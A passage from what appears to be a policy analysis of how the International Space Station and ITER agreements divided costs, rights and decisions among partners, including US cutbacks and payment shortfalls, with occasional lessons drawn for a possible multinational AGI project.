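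Europe's obligations also changed after the 1998 agreements. In 2000 NASA asked ESA to redesign the Nodes so that they could take over functions planned for the American habitation module. In exchange, NASA agreed to buy some American equipment. This left ESA with a financial imbalance, which it accepted because it feared the equipment would cost more than NASA estimated. NASA ordered further changes in 2002 and compensated ESA mainly by releasing it from delivering most of a set of refrigerators. In a separate deal, NASA told ESA to build one windowed observation module instead of two. NASA's own obligations stayed the same, and the two agencies settled the difference later. By ESA's account, NASA's changing needs prompted these adjustments and ESA had to adapt, though it received some compensation each time.

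The order of delivery may have helped Europe. NASA launched the Columbus laboratory before receiving everything it was due under the barter. Node 3, the last item, was still awaiting shipment in May 2009, more than a year after Columbus reached the station (ESA, *The European-built Node 3 module is ready to leave Turin*, 2009). There is no sign that the agencies planned this order as a safeguard, and delays may explain it. Even so, a partner that still has something valuable to deliver is in a better position than one that has delivered everything and is waiting for its reward.

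Partners still trade this way. SpacePolicyOnline's *Russia Agrees to ISS Operations, Seat-Swaps, Through 2030* reported that in July 2026 the heads of NASA and the Russian space agency agreed to keep carrying each other's crew members without exchanging money.

### Who decides

Decisions about operating and using the station start in specialist panels, which have one member from each agency and decide by consensus. If a panel cannot agree, the question goes to the Multilateral Coordination Board, which NASA chairs. The Board also aims for consensus, but if it cannot reach one within the time required, "the Chairman is authorized to take decisions".

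The MOU limits the chair's power to make decisions. A partner that objects can start formal consultations and, while they continue, refuse to carry out the decision on its own elements. The chair can decide only issues that are mainly technical or programmatic. For others, such as those with a political side, the partners have only consultation and dispute settlement. The Board's decisions also cannot change rights that the MOU specifically grants, so the chair could reschedule a European experiment but could not change Europe's share of electrical power to 5%.

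These protections shield a partner from interference better than they secure what it needs. If NASA decided to rearrange the station's power lines in a way that required changes inside Columbus, ESA could decline to make those changes while the two sides talked, but it could not use the same right to make NASA install a power line that ESA wanted. The MOU also has no test for whether a dispute is technical or political, and large disputes are usually both. A decision to reduce the crew, for example, might be a response to a technical fault, a budget cut or a change of policy, and NASA would have an interest in calling it technical.

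A similar system governed design and construction. NASA chaired the control board, and ESA could appeal the chair's decisions to a committee that the two agencies co-chaired. During an appeal, ESA did not have to change its own hardware, but NASA could go ahead with NASA's. Because the other laboratories attached to American hardware, this could settle much of the question for everyone. Ferrazzani and Farand acknowledge that the lead role in practice let the United States impose specifications on the other partners, with the resulting costs.

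NASA has authority over some matters from the outset. It certifies that the station as a whole is safe, and it decides what to do in an emergency if there is no agreed procedure and no time to consult. At the other extreme, the panel that assigns astronauts to crews has a rotating chair and makes all its decisions by consensus.

The lead state also has a stronger position on new capabilities. Under Article 14 of the IGA, a partner that wants to add one always needs US agreement, while the United States needs another partner's agreement only if the addition would affect that partner's hardware or transport. An addition cannot reduce any partner's existing rights without that partner's consent.

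### What a partner can enforce

The agreements define shares precisely but provide few means of enforcing them. The IGA makes only financial obligations subject to available appropriations. Under Article 16 of the NASA–ESA memorandum, the "ability of each Party to carry out its obligations" depends on appropriated funds, even when the obligation is not financial. Both parties also agree to give the station high priority in their budget plans.

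Ferrazzani and Farand do not share Spradling's doubts about the executive agreement. They argue that its form did not make the American commitment less valuable or less enforceable, and only required the negotiators to stay within existing American law. They may well be right, but the question matters less because the funding clause would have excused a shortfall even if the Senate had ratified the agreement as a treaty.

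The clause also helps the allies. When France signed the IGA in 1998, it attached a declaration that it would not finance the station beyond its original commitment. The European governments spent much of the following year debating whether this was a legal reservation. They took no formal step, and France agreed to pay a smaller share of ESA's variable costs. Partners outside Europe were not affected.

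A partner that suffers a loss usually cannot claim damages. Under Article 16 of the IGA, the partner states waive claims against one another, and against one another's contractors, for damage arising from station activities. The waiver covers lost property, lost revenue and loss of use, with exceptions that include wilful misconduct and intellectual property claims. It is meant to let partners work together without fear of ruinous lawsuits, which makes sense for accidents. It is less clear whether the waiver would block a claim over a module that the lead state never built, because it covers activities that implement the agreement and cancelling a module is arguably the opposite. Even if the waiver did not apply, a claimant would still have to overcome the funding clause.

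A contribution also gives a partner little right to the others' technical knowledge. Article 19 requires partners to transfer the technical data needed to carry out their responsibilities, but both sides to a transfer must consider the data necessary, and no state has to break its own laws to provide them. The supplier can mark data as restricted for export control or commercial reasons, and the recipient may then use them only for the station. Europe receives what it needs to operate Columbus safely and attach it to an American module, but it has no right to learn how to build the American module. In an AGI project with a clause like this, American export law would determine what the partners learned about the model.

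Under Article 18 of the MOU, disputes go first to designated officials and then to the heads of the agencies. Any partner may then request talks between governments under the IGA, and the other government must agree to them promptly. If the partner thinks the matter concerns all the partners, the United States must convene them, even when the complaint is about the United States. After that, the dispute can go to mediation or arbitration only if both sides agree. Canada and Europe exchanged letters in 1988 confirming that they were willing to go to arbitration, but they did not exchange such letters again in 1998. Decisions stay in effect during the talks, except where a partner may hold back on its own elements.

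In 2014, Ferrazzani and Farand, who had first-hand knowledge of the system, praised it for orderly decisions "without a trace of dispute". Decades without arbitration are some evidence that the partnership works. But partners would also avoid formal disputes if they saw little to gain from them, since a government that can only ask for a meeting may prefer to settle quietly for what it can get.

When a partner gives notice of withdrawal, all the partners must try to agree on terms before it leaves. Europe or Japan, unlike Canada, could in principle negotiate over the future of its hardware, but its laboratory would be attached to a station 400 kilometres up, and it would lose the power, crew time and transport that made the laboratory useful. The United States may withdraw on the same notice, and the withdrawal article does not require it to keep the station running for the remaining partners.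 Although the exit clause is formally equal, a US withdrawal would therefore affect the other partners much more than the withdrawal of any other partner would.

The NASA–ESA memorandum contains only one penalty, in Article 9.8, and the Russian version is nearly identical. If a partner fails to operate its own elements or provide its share of the common costs, the partners meet to discuss what to do. They might, "for example", reduce that partner's allocations. The reduction is not automatic, and the article does not specify who could impose it on a partner that objected. The article covers only failures in operation, so it would not apply to a lead state that cancelled a promised module before building it. An ally that withheld its share of the running costs in protest would risk losing some of its crew hours and electrical power.

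## American cuts to the station from 2001 and what partners could do

Three years after the 1998 signing, the United States began cancelling parts of the station it had promised. The MOUs listed three American elements that never reached the station: a habitation module for the crew, a rescue vehicle for seven people, and a module with a large centrifuge for biology experiments. NASA gave up the first two mainly to save money, and the third because US goals in space had changed.

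### Housing and rescue for seven

In January 2001 NASA announced that it needed another $4 billion over five years to finish and operate the station, and by May the figure had risen to $4.8 billion. GAO's *Space Station* (2002), a report by Congress's auditors, attributes the extra cost to poorly defined requirements, changes in content, delays and weak oversight. NASA had focused on staying within each year's budget and had never estimated the station's lifetime cost.

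A law capped spending on station development at $25 billion. NASA's head, Daniel Goldin, told Congress he would stay under the cap by moving money away from parts of the station outside the American "core", according to the American Institute of Physics. The Bush administration directed NASA to defer the habitation module and the rescue vehicle, drop the propulsion module and spend less on research. NASA's testimony, published by SpaceRef, describes the two modules and the vehicle as costly and still early in development. This made them the easiest to cut, although the partners' crew time depended on the habitation module and the rescue vehicle.

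NASA had added the rescue vehicle in 1997, at an estimated cost of $1.5 billion, after deciding that Russia's Soyuz capsules were unsuitable for bringing home a sick or injured astronaut. In June 2002 it told Congress that it would pursue an "orderly shutdown" of the project and consider a multipurpose vehicle instead, according to a letter from the House Science Committee Democrats (2002). The first replacement NASA proposed, the Orbital Space Plane, never flew either.

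NASA's advisory council recommended a modest budget to restart the habitation module, FlightGlobal reported, but NASA never built it.

### A fixed share of fewer hours

The cuts did not change the partners' percentage shares. But without housing and rescue for seven, the crew stayed at three, and NASA estimated that maintaining the station took at least 2.5 people during assembly. That left the equivalent of at most half a person for research, compared with four and a half for a crew of seven. According to GAO, planned research time fell from more than 100 hours a week to a minimum of 20, and by mid-2002 the crew had not reached even that.

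| Partner | Share of crew time | Hours a week if the total is 100 | Hours a week if the total is 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Japan | 12.8% | 12.8 | 2.6 |
| Europe | 8.3% | 8.3 | 1.7 |
| Canada | 2.3% | 2.3 | 0.5 |

The last column is NASA's own calculation for a crew of three. The column before it applies the same percentages to the earlier plan. This is only a rough comparison, because Russia's crew time would have been counted separately once the crew reached seven.

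Europe can use five racks in Columbus, so 1.7 hours of crew time a week would have been about 20 minutes per rack. NASA officials told GAO that nearly every experiment needs some attention from the crew, if only to take a sample or read an instrument. Europe could therefore have kept its 51% of the laboratory but been unable to use much of it.

Washington does not seem to have aimed the cuts at its allies. NASA's own allocation was only 7.7 hours a week, the same as Russia's. NASA also cut its planned research facilities from 27 to 20 and its station research budget by about $1 billion over five years. Still, the United States chose these savings itself, and GAO found that NASA had not reconciled the smaller programme with its existing partner agreements.

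An ally with a tenth of a data centre's running time could lose out in the same way if the lead state built only half the promised power supply, or if its own services took up most of the machines. The station agreements guaranteed no minimum number of hours. If an AGI agreement guaranteed one alongside the percentage, the loss would at least be a clear breach.

### Letters, meetings and withheld money

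Cline and colleagues, writing in 2002, called the cuts a "budget-driven unilateral decision", but also reported that NASA had hardly ever needed to overrule its partners in the station's management bodies. Both can be true because the United States made the decision through its own budget, in which the partners had no say. The consensus rule worked well for questions that came before the management bodies, but crew size was not decided there.

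On 2 November 2001 Herbert Diehl, a German official who spoke for the European governments on the station, wrote to the State Department that nothing in the agreements lets a partner cancel a listed element unilaterally (reproduced in SpaceRef's *Letters from ESA to the House Science Committee Chair*, 2001). He asked whether the United States was already planning changes covered by Article 23.3 of the IGA, which requires early notice of significant design changes that may affect other partners. He wanted full use of Columbus, with crew time based on seven astronauts, and an answer before ESA's ministers met two weeks later. Canada also wrote to the State Department, and both asked for senior-level meetings (*International partners concerned about NASA's role in ISS*, 2001).

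Diehl was correct that the agreements contain no right to cancel, but the United States could reply that its obligations depended on appropriated funds. Europe was also relying on a treaty that was not yet in force for Europe.

At Edinburgh on 14 and 15 November, ESA's ministers approved about €847 million for operating and using the station from 2002 to 2006, according to ESA's *The Edinburgh Ministerial Council* (2001). They made the last 60%, or about €508 million, conditional on NASA confirming the original agreement, according to ESA's *Space serving European citizens* (2001).

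In December, Flight International reported that ESA, Canada and Japan had called the American cuts "unacceptable", that ESA was threatening to leave and that Japan planned to renegotiate its commitment. The report of a threat to leave warrants some caution, because it comes from a short news item and the ministers had said publicly a few weeks earlier that ESA would meet all its obligations.

The conditional budget was the most forceful step any of the three took, but withholding the money for long would have hurt Europe too, because it was for Europe's own work on the station, including a cargo ship called the Automated Transfer Vehicle (ATV). ESA's ministers released some of the money on 27 May 2003, according to ESA's *Ministerial Council, Paris, 2003* (2008). Times Higher Education's *Securing Europe's access to space, now and for the future* reports that it went to time-critical work,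 mainly on the cargo ship and ground facilities. NASA had not restored the larger crew when the ministers released the money.

The partners met in Paris in June 2002 and agreed on little more than a timetable, according to *Partners make little progress on ISS issues* (2002). They gave NASA until late in the year to find a solution. Before another meeting that December, ESA's director general, Antonio Rodotà, was still insisting on a crew of six or seven, FlightGlobal reported. Two months after that meeting, on 1 February 2003, the partners faced a more urgent problem when the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth.

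The letters and requests for meetings were close to the consultations that the treaty provides for, but no partner appears to have taken the cuts to mediation or arbitration. Ferrazzani and Farand are right that there were no disputes if they mean formal proceedings, but Diehl's letter was plainly a disagreement about what the United States owed.

### The centrifuge Japan built for NASA

The centrifuge module was an American element that Japan's space agency, JAXA, was building as part of the payment for launching Kibo, the Japanese laboratory, on the shuttle. The equipment would have spun animals and plants to give them partial gravity, so that biologists could compare its effects with those of weightlessness. JAXA's *宇宙にかける「きぼう」* (2011), a history of Japan's part in the station written by people who worked on it, follows the project to its end.

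In January 2004 President Bush announced that the United States would finish the station and retire the shuttle by 2010, then return astronauts to the Moon. A year later the heads of the station agencies met in Montreal and endorsed a plan to launch every partner's elements in 28 shuttle flights. At the meeting NASA told Japan that it was reviewing its research on the station and might redirect some elements, according to SpaceNews.

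In March 2005 Masanori Shinano, an official at Japan's science ministry, warned publicly against cancellation. He acknowledged that the centrifuge belonged to NASA and that Japanese researchers had no plans to use it. But he worried that Japan might have nothing to show for its $700 million investment, which would make it harder to win public money for large space projects and make Japan wary of working with NASA again. In August NASA stopped work on the animal habitats meant for the module, saying it wanted the money for its new crew vehicle and other priorities. SpaceNews noted that the United States would ultimately decide whether to launch the module.

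In late September NASA presented a plan for at most 18 flights, replacing the 28-flight plan that had stood for about eight months. The new plan left out the centrifuge, which NASA had judged unnecessary for its new exploration goals. Japan's science ministry described the plan as a proposal that still had to be coordinated with the partners, but NASA did not restore the centrifuge.

JAXA asked NASA to launch Kibo early and to guarantee all three flights it needed. It also asked for transport, crew time and power once the laboratory was in orbit, and for quick agreement on the station's final form. Japan got much of this. In March 2006 the agency heads settled on 16 flights, moved Columbus and Kibo forward in the sequence and planned for a crew of six in 2009. All of Kibo eventually flew on the shuttle, and JAXA's chronology lists no replacement payment for the launches.

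So Japan received the service it had bartered for, but it had spent $700 million on equipment nobody would use. A former senior official told SpaceNews that JAXA had "no choice but to accept" NASA's decisions, and that cancellation could even be a relief because JAXA was short of money for its other plans.

Japan could not bargain by withholding the centrifuge, because NASA no longer wanted it. ESA had more leverage with Node 3, which NASA still needed when Columbus flew. Any ally that contributes specialised hardware runs the same risk as Japan, because the lead state can make the contribution worthless by changing its own goals. An ally could spend years building equipment for one method of training AI models, only for the American developers to switch to a method that doesn't need it.

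In the same revision, Russia lost a planned power module that the shuttle was to carry, and NASA agreed to supply the Russian part of the station with electricity as a direct substitute. Japan, by contrast, received assurances about launches it had already been promised.

### Waiting for Columbus and Kibo

After the Columbia accident, construction stopped and NASA cut the crew from three to two while the shuttles were grounded. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Announces Downsizing of Space Station Crew* reported that NASA and its partners were prepared to abandon the station temporarily if they could not keep it supplied with water and other necessities. The crew of two had even less time for research than in the 2002 calculation.

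Kibo's flight hardware reached Florida in May and June 2003. The first part launched to the station in March 2008, and the main laboratory followed a few months later. Although Japan was already a partner in the station, it paid the Russian space agency for research time there while Kibo was still on the ground. Japan's protein-crystal experiments flew six times over three years, in the Russian service module and the American laboratory.

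Japan also owed a large contribution to running costs for such a small crew. According to JAXA, its share of the common costs in mid-2003 was six tonnes or more of cargo a year with three people aboard. Japan was negotiating to keep the amount at about that level when the crew grew to six or seven.

The United States caused only part of the delay. The late arrival of Russia's Zvezda had already contributed to one postponement of Kibo. In August 2002, six months before the accident, Japan's space commission moved the launches to fiscal years 2005 to 2007, citing the American review but also the state of its own preparations and the need to develop the laboratory safely. The accident then affected every partner, including the United States. Ferrazzani and Farand see the solidarity that a "genuine partnership" requires in how the partners absorbed almost three years of extra costs and delays.

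There is a good case that the partnership worked in the end. Both laboratories flew, the crew reached six in 2009, and no partner left. Europe gets 13 hours of crew time a week, almost eight times the 1.7 hours NASA calculated in 2002. The 1998 treaty assumed 10 to 15 years of cooperation, according to Ferrazzani and Farand, and Columbus has been in orbit for more than 18. A partner that left in 2001 would have lost these benefits.

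This is strong evidence that the partners benefited from staying, but weaker evidence that they could enforce their rights. The larger crew came from keeping two Russian Soyuz capsules at the station, each with room for three people, rather than from the American rescue vehicle. Cline and colleagues describe an earlier arrangement under which NASA could ask the Russian agency for extra capsules in return for compensation. By cancelling its own rescue vehicle, the United States had made the crew time of Europe, Japan and Canada more dependent on Russia.

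The partners' protests probably helped too, though it is hard to say how much. They had told NASA that they would not accept three people as the final crew, and GAO warned that NASA risked losing their support. But American scientists and legislators also wanted a larger crew. In 2005 the House passed a bill that would have required NASA to make the station able to support at least six astronauts, a provision the White House opposed. The allies therefore shared a goal with part of Congress, and this may have mattered more than the €508 million that Europe had held back.

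The delays also hurt researchers badly. Japan first selected experiments for Kibo's laboratory in fiscal 1993, but full use of the laboratory began only in August 2008. Saito, who co-wrote the JAXA history's chapter on these years, writes that the Americans sometimes threw away accumulated design work with surprising ease, and that Japan had to argue each time to limit the damage. He also thinks these struggles earned Japan a reputation as a reliable partner. Both claims seem plausible, and that reputation may partly explain why NASA protected Kibo's three flights.

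### Extending the station, then retiring it

Extensions gave the partners back some of the time they had lost. In March 2010 the agency heads agreed to continue operating the station until 2020, and Japan made its own decision that August. In January 2014 the Obama administration announced an extension to at least 2024, and ESA's ministers joined it nearly three years later. On 31 December 2021 the Biden administration announced an extension through 2030, and Europe and Japan agreed to it in November 2022.

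For the last two extensions, Washington announced a date and the partners then decided whether to pay for their part. They could decline, but Columbus could not work without the American part of the station, so the United States could in effect set the latest end date for everyone. Each extension also committed the partners to more years of common costs. They accepted these costs, presumably because they had waited so long for their laboratories and because a few more years of operation bought much more research for the money than starting again.

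The partners will also depend on the United States to retire the station. In 2024 NASA hired SpaceX to build the vehicle that will push it out of orbit, along with the partners' Columbus and Kibo modules. American plans now run to at least 2032, but Russia's agreement of July 2026 covers operations only through 2030.

The United States is moving ahead with plans for a privately owned outpost to follow the station, according to Aviation Week's *NASA's Future In Low Earth Orbit Is Riding On Commercial Stations*. The 1998 agreements give Europe, Japan and Canada no share in it, because their rights apply to the elements listed in the treaty's annex. They can buy or barter for time from the owner, but they would need a new agreement for a guaranteed share. NASA had also offered the same partners roles in the Gateway, a planned station near the Moon, before cancelling that project too.

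## The ITER Agreement of 2006: unequal contributions, equal access to results

In November 2006 the United States signed the ITER agreement as one of six junior members. The space station's agreements divide its use in fixed percentages, but ITER's members divided only the costs and the work that way. In the preamble to the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006), they promised to share scientific and technological benefits "equally among the Parties for fusion energy research purposes". They promised to share all other benefits "on an equitable basis", a looser standard that would cover any profits from fusion power.

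### Dividing the cost and the work

The negotiators first agreed that Europe, as host, would pay 50% of the construction cost and the other six members 10% each. These shares add up to 110% because they include an extra 10% of the original estimate, which the members can unanimously agree to add if the original sum is not enough (European Commission, *Proposal for a Council Decision*, 2006). Europe pays five-elevenths (45.5%) of both the original estimate and any addition, and each other member pays one-eleventh (9.1%).

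Europe's share will fall to 34% once the machine is running. Japan and the United States will pay 13% each, and China, India, South Korea and Russia 10% each. *Nuclear fusion*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Evroux, 2026), lists the same operating shares twenty years after the agreement. If running ITER cost €400 million in a given year, the United States would pay €52 million and South Korea €40 million, but both would have the same rights to the results.

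The members planned to provide more than 80% of the construction resources in kind. They split the machine into about 90 packages and assigned each to one or more members. A member buys its parts through its own "domestic agency", usually from its own industry, and delivers them to France. The percentages are therefore shares of a value agreed in advance. If a European part costs twice the estimate, Europe pays the difference and its official share stays at five-elevenths.

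Several members make the same kind of part. For example, Europe builds five of the nine sectors of the vacuum vessel that will hold the plasma, and South Korea builds four. Europe's contractors finished their last one in October 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026). Using one manufacturer would have been simpler, and the Commission's memorandum gives no reason for the split. The most likely reason is that each member wanted its own companies to learn how to build the difficult parts of a fusion reactor, including skills, such as welding a sector, that they could not learn from a patent licence.

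Splitting the work also creates more places where something can go wrong. Slides by ITER's Becoulet list repairs to four sectors already at the site and to one still at a European supplier. Sectors from both supply chains needed repairs, so the split was not necessarily to blame, but the ITER Organization had to deal with both chains at once.

NASA had tried to keep its allies off the station's critical path, whereas ITER's members made one another responsible for essential parts. The vessel cannot be closed if a sector is missing. The Commission called this a high degree of interdependency. Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) reported that Russia was still a member in September 2026 despite EU sanctions, and this interdependency is probably one reason why. It gives each member leverage, but the leverage is awkward to use because withholding a part also delays the results that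 member has been paying for.

### What Japan received for accepting France

By December 2003 the negotiators were deadlocked over whether to build ITER at Cadarache in southern France or Rokkasho in Japan. Ministers chose Cadarache at a meeting in Moscow on 28 June 2005, after Europe and Japan had worked out what the host and the losing bidder would each receive.

Japan did well in the negotiations. Europe agreed to let Japanese suppliers make some of the hardware it had promised to provide, worth about 10% of construction costs. Japan's own contribution was also about 10%, so its industry could expect roughly a fifth of the work while Japan paid a tenth of the cost. Europe also accepted that Japan would have more staff posts than its contribution justified, and promised to support a Japanese nominee for director-general. Europe and Japan would each put €339 million into the Broader Approach,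 a programme of joint fusion research in Japan.

Japan received work, posts and research money, but no better access to ITER's results than the other members. It could ask for so much because it had a site of its own to offer and the parties wanted a consensus. Canada had also hoped to host ITER, but it withdrew from the talks in December 2003 and is not a member.

As host, Europe must also supply the land free of charge, along with roads that can take the largest components, a grid connection for pulses of up to 500 megawatts and an international school for the staff's children. Allies might make similar deals over the site of an AGI data centre, but only if the United States were willing to put an important one abroad.

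### Owning an invention and licensing it

An annex to the Agreement sets out the members' obligations to one another over inventions and distinguishes two kinds of intellectual property. Background property is what its owner developed before the Agreement took effect or outside the project. Generated property is what a member, its contractors or the ITER Organization creates in the course of ITER work.

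The distinction matters because a contractor has a motive to present a new invention as an old one. To prevent this, a company must declare its background property before it wins the contract, according to *Intellectual Property in the ITER Legal Framework* (Grammatico, 2013), slides by one of the ITER Organization's legal advisers. The company can change the declaration later only if the ITER Organization accepts its justification, and it cannot declare its reports secret midway through the contract.

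The member whose side made the invention keeps it. The member, its domestic agency or the contractor may take out patents in every country, and national law settles which of them is the owner. The ITER Organization owns whatever its staff invent, including staff on loan from a member. The other members receive licences, which means permission to use the invention, and the terms depend on what they want it for:

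| Intended use | Invention made for ITER | Older technology in an ITER part, not secret | Older trade secrets in an ITER part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publicly funded fusion research | Free, irrevocable licence | Free, irrevocable licence if ITER needs the technology | Best efforts to license the secret or supply the part, for payment |
| Commercial fusion | Licence on terms as good as other licensees get; the owner may charge | Best efforts to supply the part or license the technology | Best efforts to supply the part or license the technology |
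| Anything else | Encouragement only | Encouragement only | Encouragement only |

"Best efforts" obliges a member to try, but does not guarantee that the company will agree to a sale.

Members find out about one another's inventions through a shared database. Takano (2016), in *The framework for sharing ITER intellectual property*, explains that agencies and contractors declare their property there, which makes it possible to license. Access therefore depends on someone recording the invention and another member noticing it and asking for it.

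### South Korea asks for a Japanese magnet technique

Suppose a Japanese contractor making one of ITER's magnets invents a better way to insulate superconducting coils, and South Korea, which covers 9.1% of the construction cost, wants to use it.

The contractor developed the technique during ITER work, so it is generated property. The contractor or the Japanese government owns it in both Japan and Korea. If a public laboratory in Korea wants the technique for fusion research, Japan must grant Korea "an irrevocable, non-exclusive, royalty-free license". Korea may pass the licence on to its own institutes and companies for publicly sponsored fusion research. Korea contributed a fifth as much as Europe, but Japan cannot use that as a reason to offer it worse terms.

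A Korean company that wanted to build commercial fusion plants would also be entitled to a licence, but the owner could charge for it. The price and other terms must be no less favourable than those the owner gives anyone else, and the owner can revoke the licence only if the licensee breaks the contract. This protects Korea well if the technique already has other buyers. If Korea is the first to ask, it has no other price to compare, and an owner that would rather keep the technique to itself could open with a very high one.

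A Korean manufacturer of hospital scanners, which also use superconducting magnets, would have no right to the technique, because the annex only encourages owners to make deals for uses outside fusion.

Now suppose the insulation depends on a resin whose recipe the contractor has kept secret since the 1990s. The ITER Organization can use the recipe free of charge to build, run and repair its machine, but must keep it confidential. Korea does not get the recipe, but Japan must do its best to arrange either a paid licence or a sale of the finished item for Korea's public research programme. In every version of the example, Japan may refuse a transfer that would break its export-control laws, because Article 20 of the Agreement gives those laws priority.

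US ITER's *Project History* repeats the American claim that a 9% share gives full access. The claim is accurate for data and nearly accurate for inventions that members make for ITER and use in public research, but it overstates access for commercial use and access to older trade secrets. The ITER Organization's *Intellectual property* more carefully describes the duty to share as "more or less stringent" depending on the use. Confidential know-how counts as intellectual property only if somebody has documented it, so no licence covers what Japanese engineers know but never wrote down. The members that build magnets gain that knowledge, regardless of how much the others contribute.

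Countries outside ITER, such as Britain and Canada, will be able to read its scientific results for free, because the ITER Organization must publish them or otherwise make them widely available after allowing time to protect any inventions. For its 9% contribution, the United States also gets licences, a vote, the right to propose and conduct experiments, and orders for its industry. Two teams cannot run different experiments in the same plasma, but the Agreement does not divide experimental time by percentage. The members have left the allocation of time to a common research programme, so nobody yet knows whether access to the machine will be equal.

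The terms would transfer badly to AI in one respect. Fusion's most valuable results are still to come, and the members will produce many of them together, whereas American AI companies already have training methods that they developed alone and keep secret. Under ITER's annex those methods would be background trade secrets, so allies could get them only if the companies agreed to sell.

### Voting, disputes and leaving

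Each member sends up to four representatives to the ITER Council, which normally meets twice a year. The most important decisions require unanimity, including the total budget, changes to the cost shares, the choice of director-general and the admission of new members. On most other questions the Council tries for consensus and then votes. The Commission gives the weights:

| Member | Construction cost | Votes during construction | Operating cost | Votes during operation |
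| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Europe | 45.5% | 3 | 34% | 6 |
| Japan | 9.1% | 1 | 13% | 3 |
| United States | 9.1% | 1 | 13% | 3 |
| China, India, South Korea and Russia (each) | 9.1% | 1 | 10% | 2 |
| Needed to pass | | 6 of 9 | | 11 of 20, from at least four members |

During construction, Europe pays nearly half the cost and has a third of the votes. It needs three other members to win a vote, and the other six can outvote it if they all agree. During operation, Europe, Japan and the United States will together have 12 votes, which is enough to meet the vote threshold, but they will still need the support of a fourth member. No ITER member can settle a deadlock alone, unlike the NASA chair on the space station. Europe's only special power is over safety and licensing decisions, which need its agreement because ITER is a nuclear installation under French law.

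A member paying 9% therefore has a veto over the size of the project and a small vote on how to run it. It can use the veto to stop the others from raising the budget, but not to make anyone pay.

Disputes go first to consultation. If that fails, either side can ask the Council's chair to mediate. The chair must hold a meeting within 30 days, finish mediating within another 60 days and recommend a solution. Arbitration follows only if both sides agree to it, as on the space station.

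Withdrawing from ITER is harder than withdrawing from the space station. No member could give notice during the first ten years, which ended in 2017, and Europe, as host, cannot give notice at all. Notice takes effect at the end of the following financial year. A member that leaves still owes its contribution to construction, and if it leaves after operation begins, it must also pay its share of dismantling the machine. Licences it has received, and those it has granted to the other members, remain in force. The annex is unclear on whether a former member would have any claim on inventions made after it left, so the Council would have to decide, and it would have little reason to favour the former member.

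Unlike the station's agreements, the ITER text in the Official Journal of the European Union does not make a member's contribution depend on the funds its legislature provides. On paper, then, the United States is more firmly bound to ITER than it ever was to the station.

### The American record as a junior partner

The United States helped to design ITER but left in 1998, before the design was finished. AIP's *ITER Agreement Signed* (2006) attributes this to worries about the project's management and predicted cost. Research Money's *US re-enters ITER talks as Canadian bid revised* attributes it to frustration over delays in choosing a site. Both may have played a part, but AIP is probably the more reliable source on American motives because it follows American science policy closely.

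President Bush announced on 30 January 2003 that the United States would return to ITER. Fusion scientists, the National Research Council and the Department of Energy had all recommended it, according to Physics Today's *US Plans to Rejoin ITER Collaboration* (2003). Despite an absence of almost five years, the country came back to the same one-eleventh share and single vote as Russia, which had stayed throughout.

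In 2005 the House voted to bar any agreement obliging the United States to fund ITER before March 2006. Sherwood Boehlert, the Republican who chaired the House Science Committee, supported ITER but wanted a plan for paying for it. He said the American fusion programme "cannot have all its current projects and ITER", AIP reported at the time. Eight years after the signing, the Department of Energy still had to finalize its cost and schedule estimates for the American parts, according to GAO's *Fusion Energy* (2014).

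The payments fell short too. Physics Today's *Scientific panel urges US to stay in ITER* found that the United States had not come close to paying 9% in any year since its return. By the end of fiscal 2017 it had contributed $1.1 billion. It paid no cash towards operations at the French site in 2016 or 2017, which left $65 million unpaid. Its 2017 hardware contribution was also about $50 million short.

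The United States stopped its cash contributions completely, while its hardware was only late or incomplete. This makes political sense, because money for hardware goes to American companies and laboratories, while the cash goes to France. In-kind contributions gave ITER some protection, since cutting American magnets would have hurt American suppliers. They also made the central organization, which needs cash to assemble everyone's parts, the easiest thing to leave unpaid.

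Congress, which has cut ITER's funding in other years, raised it for 2018 to $122 million from a planned $63 million, according to Digital Journal. More recently, the administration has pushed for cuts. The DOE Office of Science's *FY 2026 Fusion Energy Sciences Budget Request* announced a reassessment of how ITER fits into American fusion strategy. Funding fell from $200 million in fiscal 2025 to about $171 million in 2026, and the DOE Office of Science's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* asks for $77.5 million, 55% less than in 2026. The administration wants to put the savings into domestic fusion, but its request takes $93 million from ITER and raises other fusion research by only $43 million.

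These shortfalls have had few consequences for the United States. The Agreement contains no penalty for paying late, and the country has kept its seat, its vetoes and its licences. It is hard to tell how much delay the missing money caused, because faulty parts and the pandemic also held the project up. A drawback of equal access is that a member can pay less and still be entitled to all the results. A space station partner that stops paying its share of the running costs, by contrast, can lose crew hours.

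The main reason for the United States to stay in ITER was that it had no substitute. A National Academies panel, Physics Today reported, pointed out that without ITER the country would have to design, license and build a new machine to study the same physics. ITER was the only project that could study a burning plasma, which is kept hot largely by its own fusion reactions, at the scale of a power plant. That argument is strong as long as nobody else has such a machine.

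### Cost, delay and the value of waiting

Nobody has a single reliable figure for what ITER costs. Evroux puts construction at €18 billion to €22 billion, and Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) quotes the upper figure. But the EU's auditors estimated in October 2025 that Europe's contribution alone was €25.8 billion, according to Feore's *Brussels bets on fusion power* (2026). Europe's share cannot exceed the total, so these figures must measure different things. In-kind contributions probably explain much of the discrepancy, because each member pays its own suppliers and does its own accounts.

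Europe's figure had risen by €4.2 billion after the latest change of plan. The auditors warned that the EU's nuclear budget might not sustain the higher contributions, according to Science|Business' *Changes in the scope and milestones for ITER*. So the largest contributor, which is the only member not allowed to leave, could also have trouble paying.

The best measure of the delay is the date when ITER is due to start using deuterium and tritium, the fuel mix it needs for full fusion power. Members first planned this for 2026 and in 2010 moved it to 2027, according to World Nuclear News' *New schedule agreed for Iter fusion project*. The 2016 plan moved it to 2035, and the current plan, Baseline 2024, moved it to 2039. First-plasma dates are less useful because the 2016 plan called for a brief, low-energy test in 2025, while the new plan has operation starting in 2034 with a more complete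 machine, according to Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike*.

Construction has gone better since then. The ITER Organization's *37th ITER Council Meeting* (2025) reported that the project was somewhat ahead of Baseline 2024 and had spent less than planned. By late November 2026, when the seventh module was installed, Voltgrid News put the lead at about six months.

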